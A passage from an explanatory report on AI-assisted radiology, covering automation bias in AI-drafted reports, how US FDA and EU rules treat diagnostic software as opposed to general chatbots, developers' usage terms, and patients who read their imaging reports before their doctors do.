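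Starting from an AI-drafted report is hard to reconcile with the advice to read the images first, because the radiologist sees the AI's conclusion before forming one. But much of the time saved comes from not having to compose a report. A hospital could ask radiologists to write a one-line impression before they see the draft, which would keep most of the time saving, though none of these studies tested that.

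### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intention largely from how the maker describes and advertises the product. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that gives clinicians recommendations, but not software intended to analyse a medical image. A company that sells a program for finding pneumonia on X-rays therefore normally needs the FDA's permission.

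A general chatbot may return the same word for the same X-ray. These rules usually don't cover the chatbot, however people use it, as long as its developer offers it as a general assistant and doesn't claim that it diagnoses disease. If another company builds the chatbot's model into a product for reading X-rays, the rules cover that product.

The FDA clears products for particular uses, so the same model may be behind both a cleared product and an uncleared one. Aidoc (2026) announced in January that the FDA had cleared a tool for moving urgent scans up the queue, with 11 new uses. The company's First Read tool has the same underlying architecture as its cleared triage software for abdominal CT, but the FDA has not cleared First Read. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the tool had received a "breakthrough" designation for four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays. This designation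 is meant to speed up access to promising devices and is easy to mistake for approval.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the purpose the manufacturer states. Software that supplies information for diagnosis generally needs an assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. Such products also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight and specifically mentions automation bias. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The device rules already apply but, like the American ones, they don't cover a chatbot that nobody sells as a diagnostic tool.

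### Developers' terms and patients at home

Developers' terms fill part of that gap on paper. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Google states in its MedGemma documentation that the model's outputs are not intended to directly inform a diagnosis, and it leaves developers to validate what they build with it.

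These terms mainly settle who is responsible. They don't stop a model from answering, as the ClinEdge test showed.

Patients have good reasons to ask anyway. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) cites research showing that patients now open nearly half of all radiology reports before the ordering doctor sees them, and notes that some ask AI models to help interpret the results. A patient at home has no local test, no threshold for handing the case over and no second reader. OpenAI's policy calls for a licensed professional, but when the patient opens the report, the only one who has looked at the scan may be the radiologist who wrote it.
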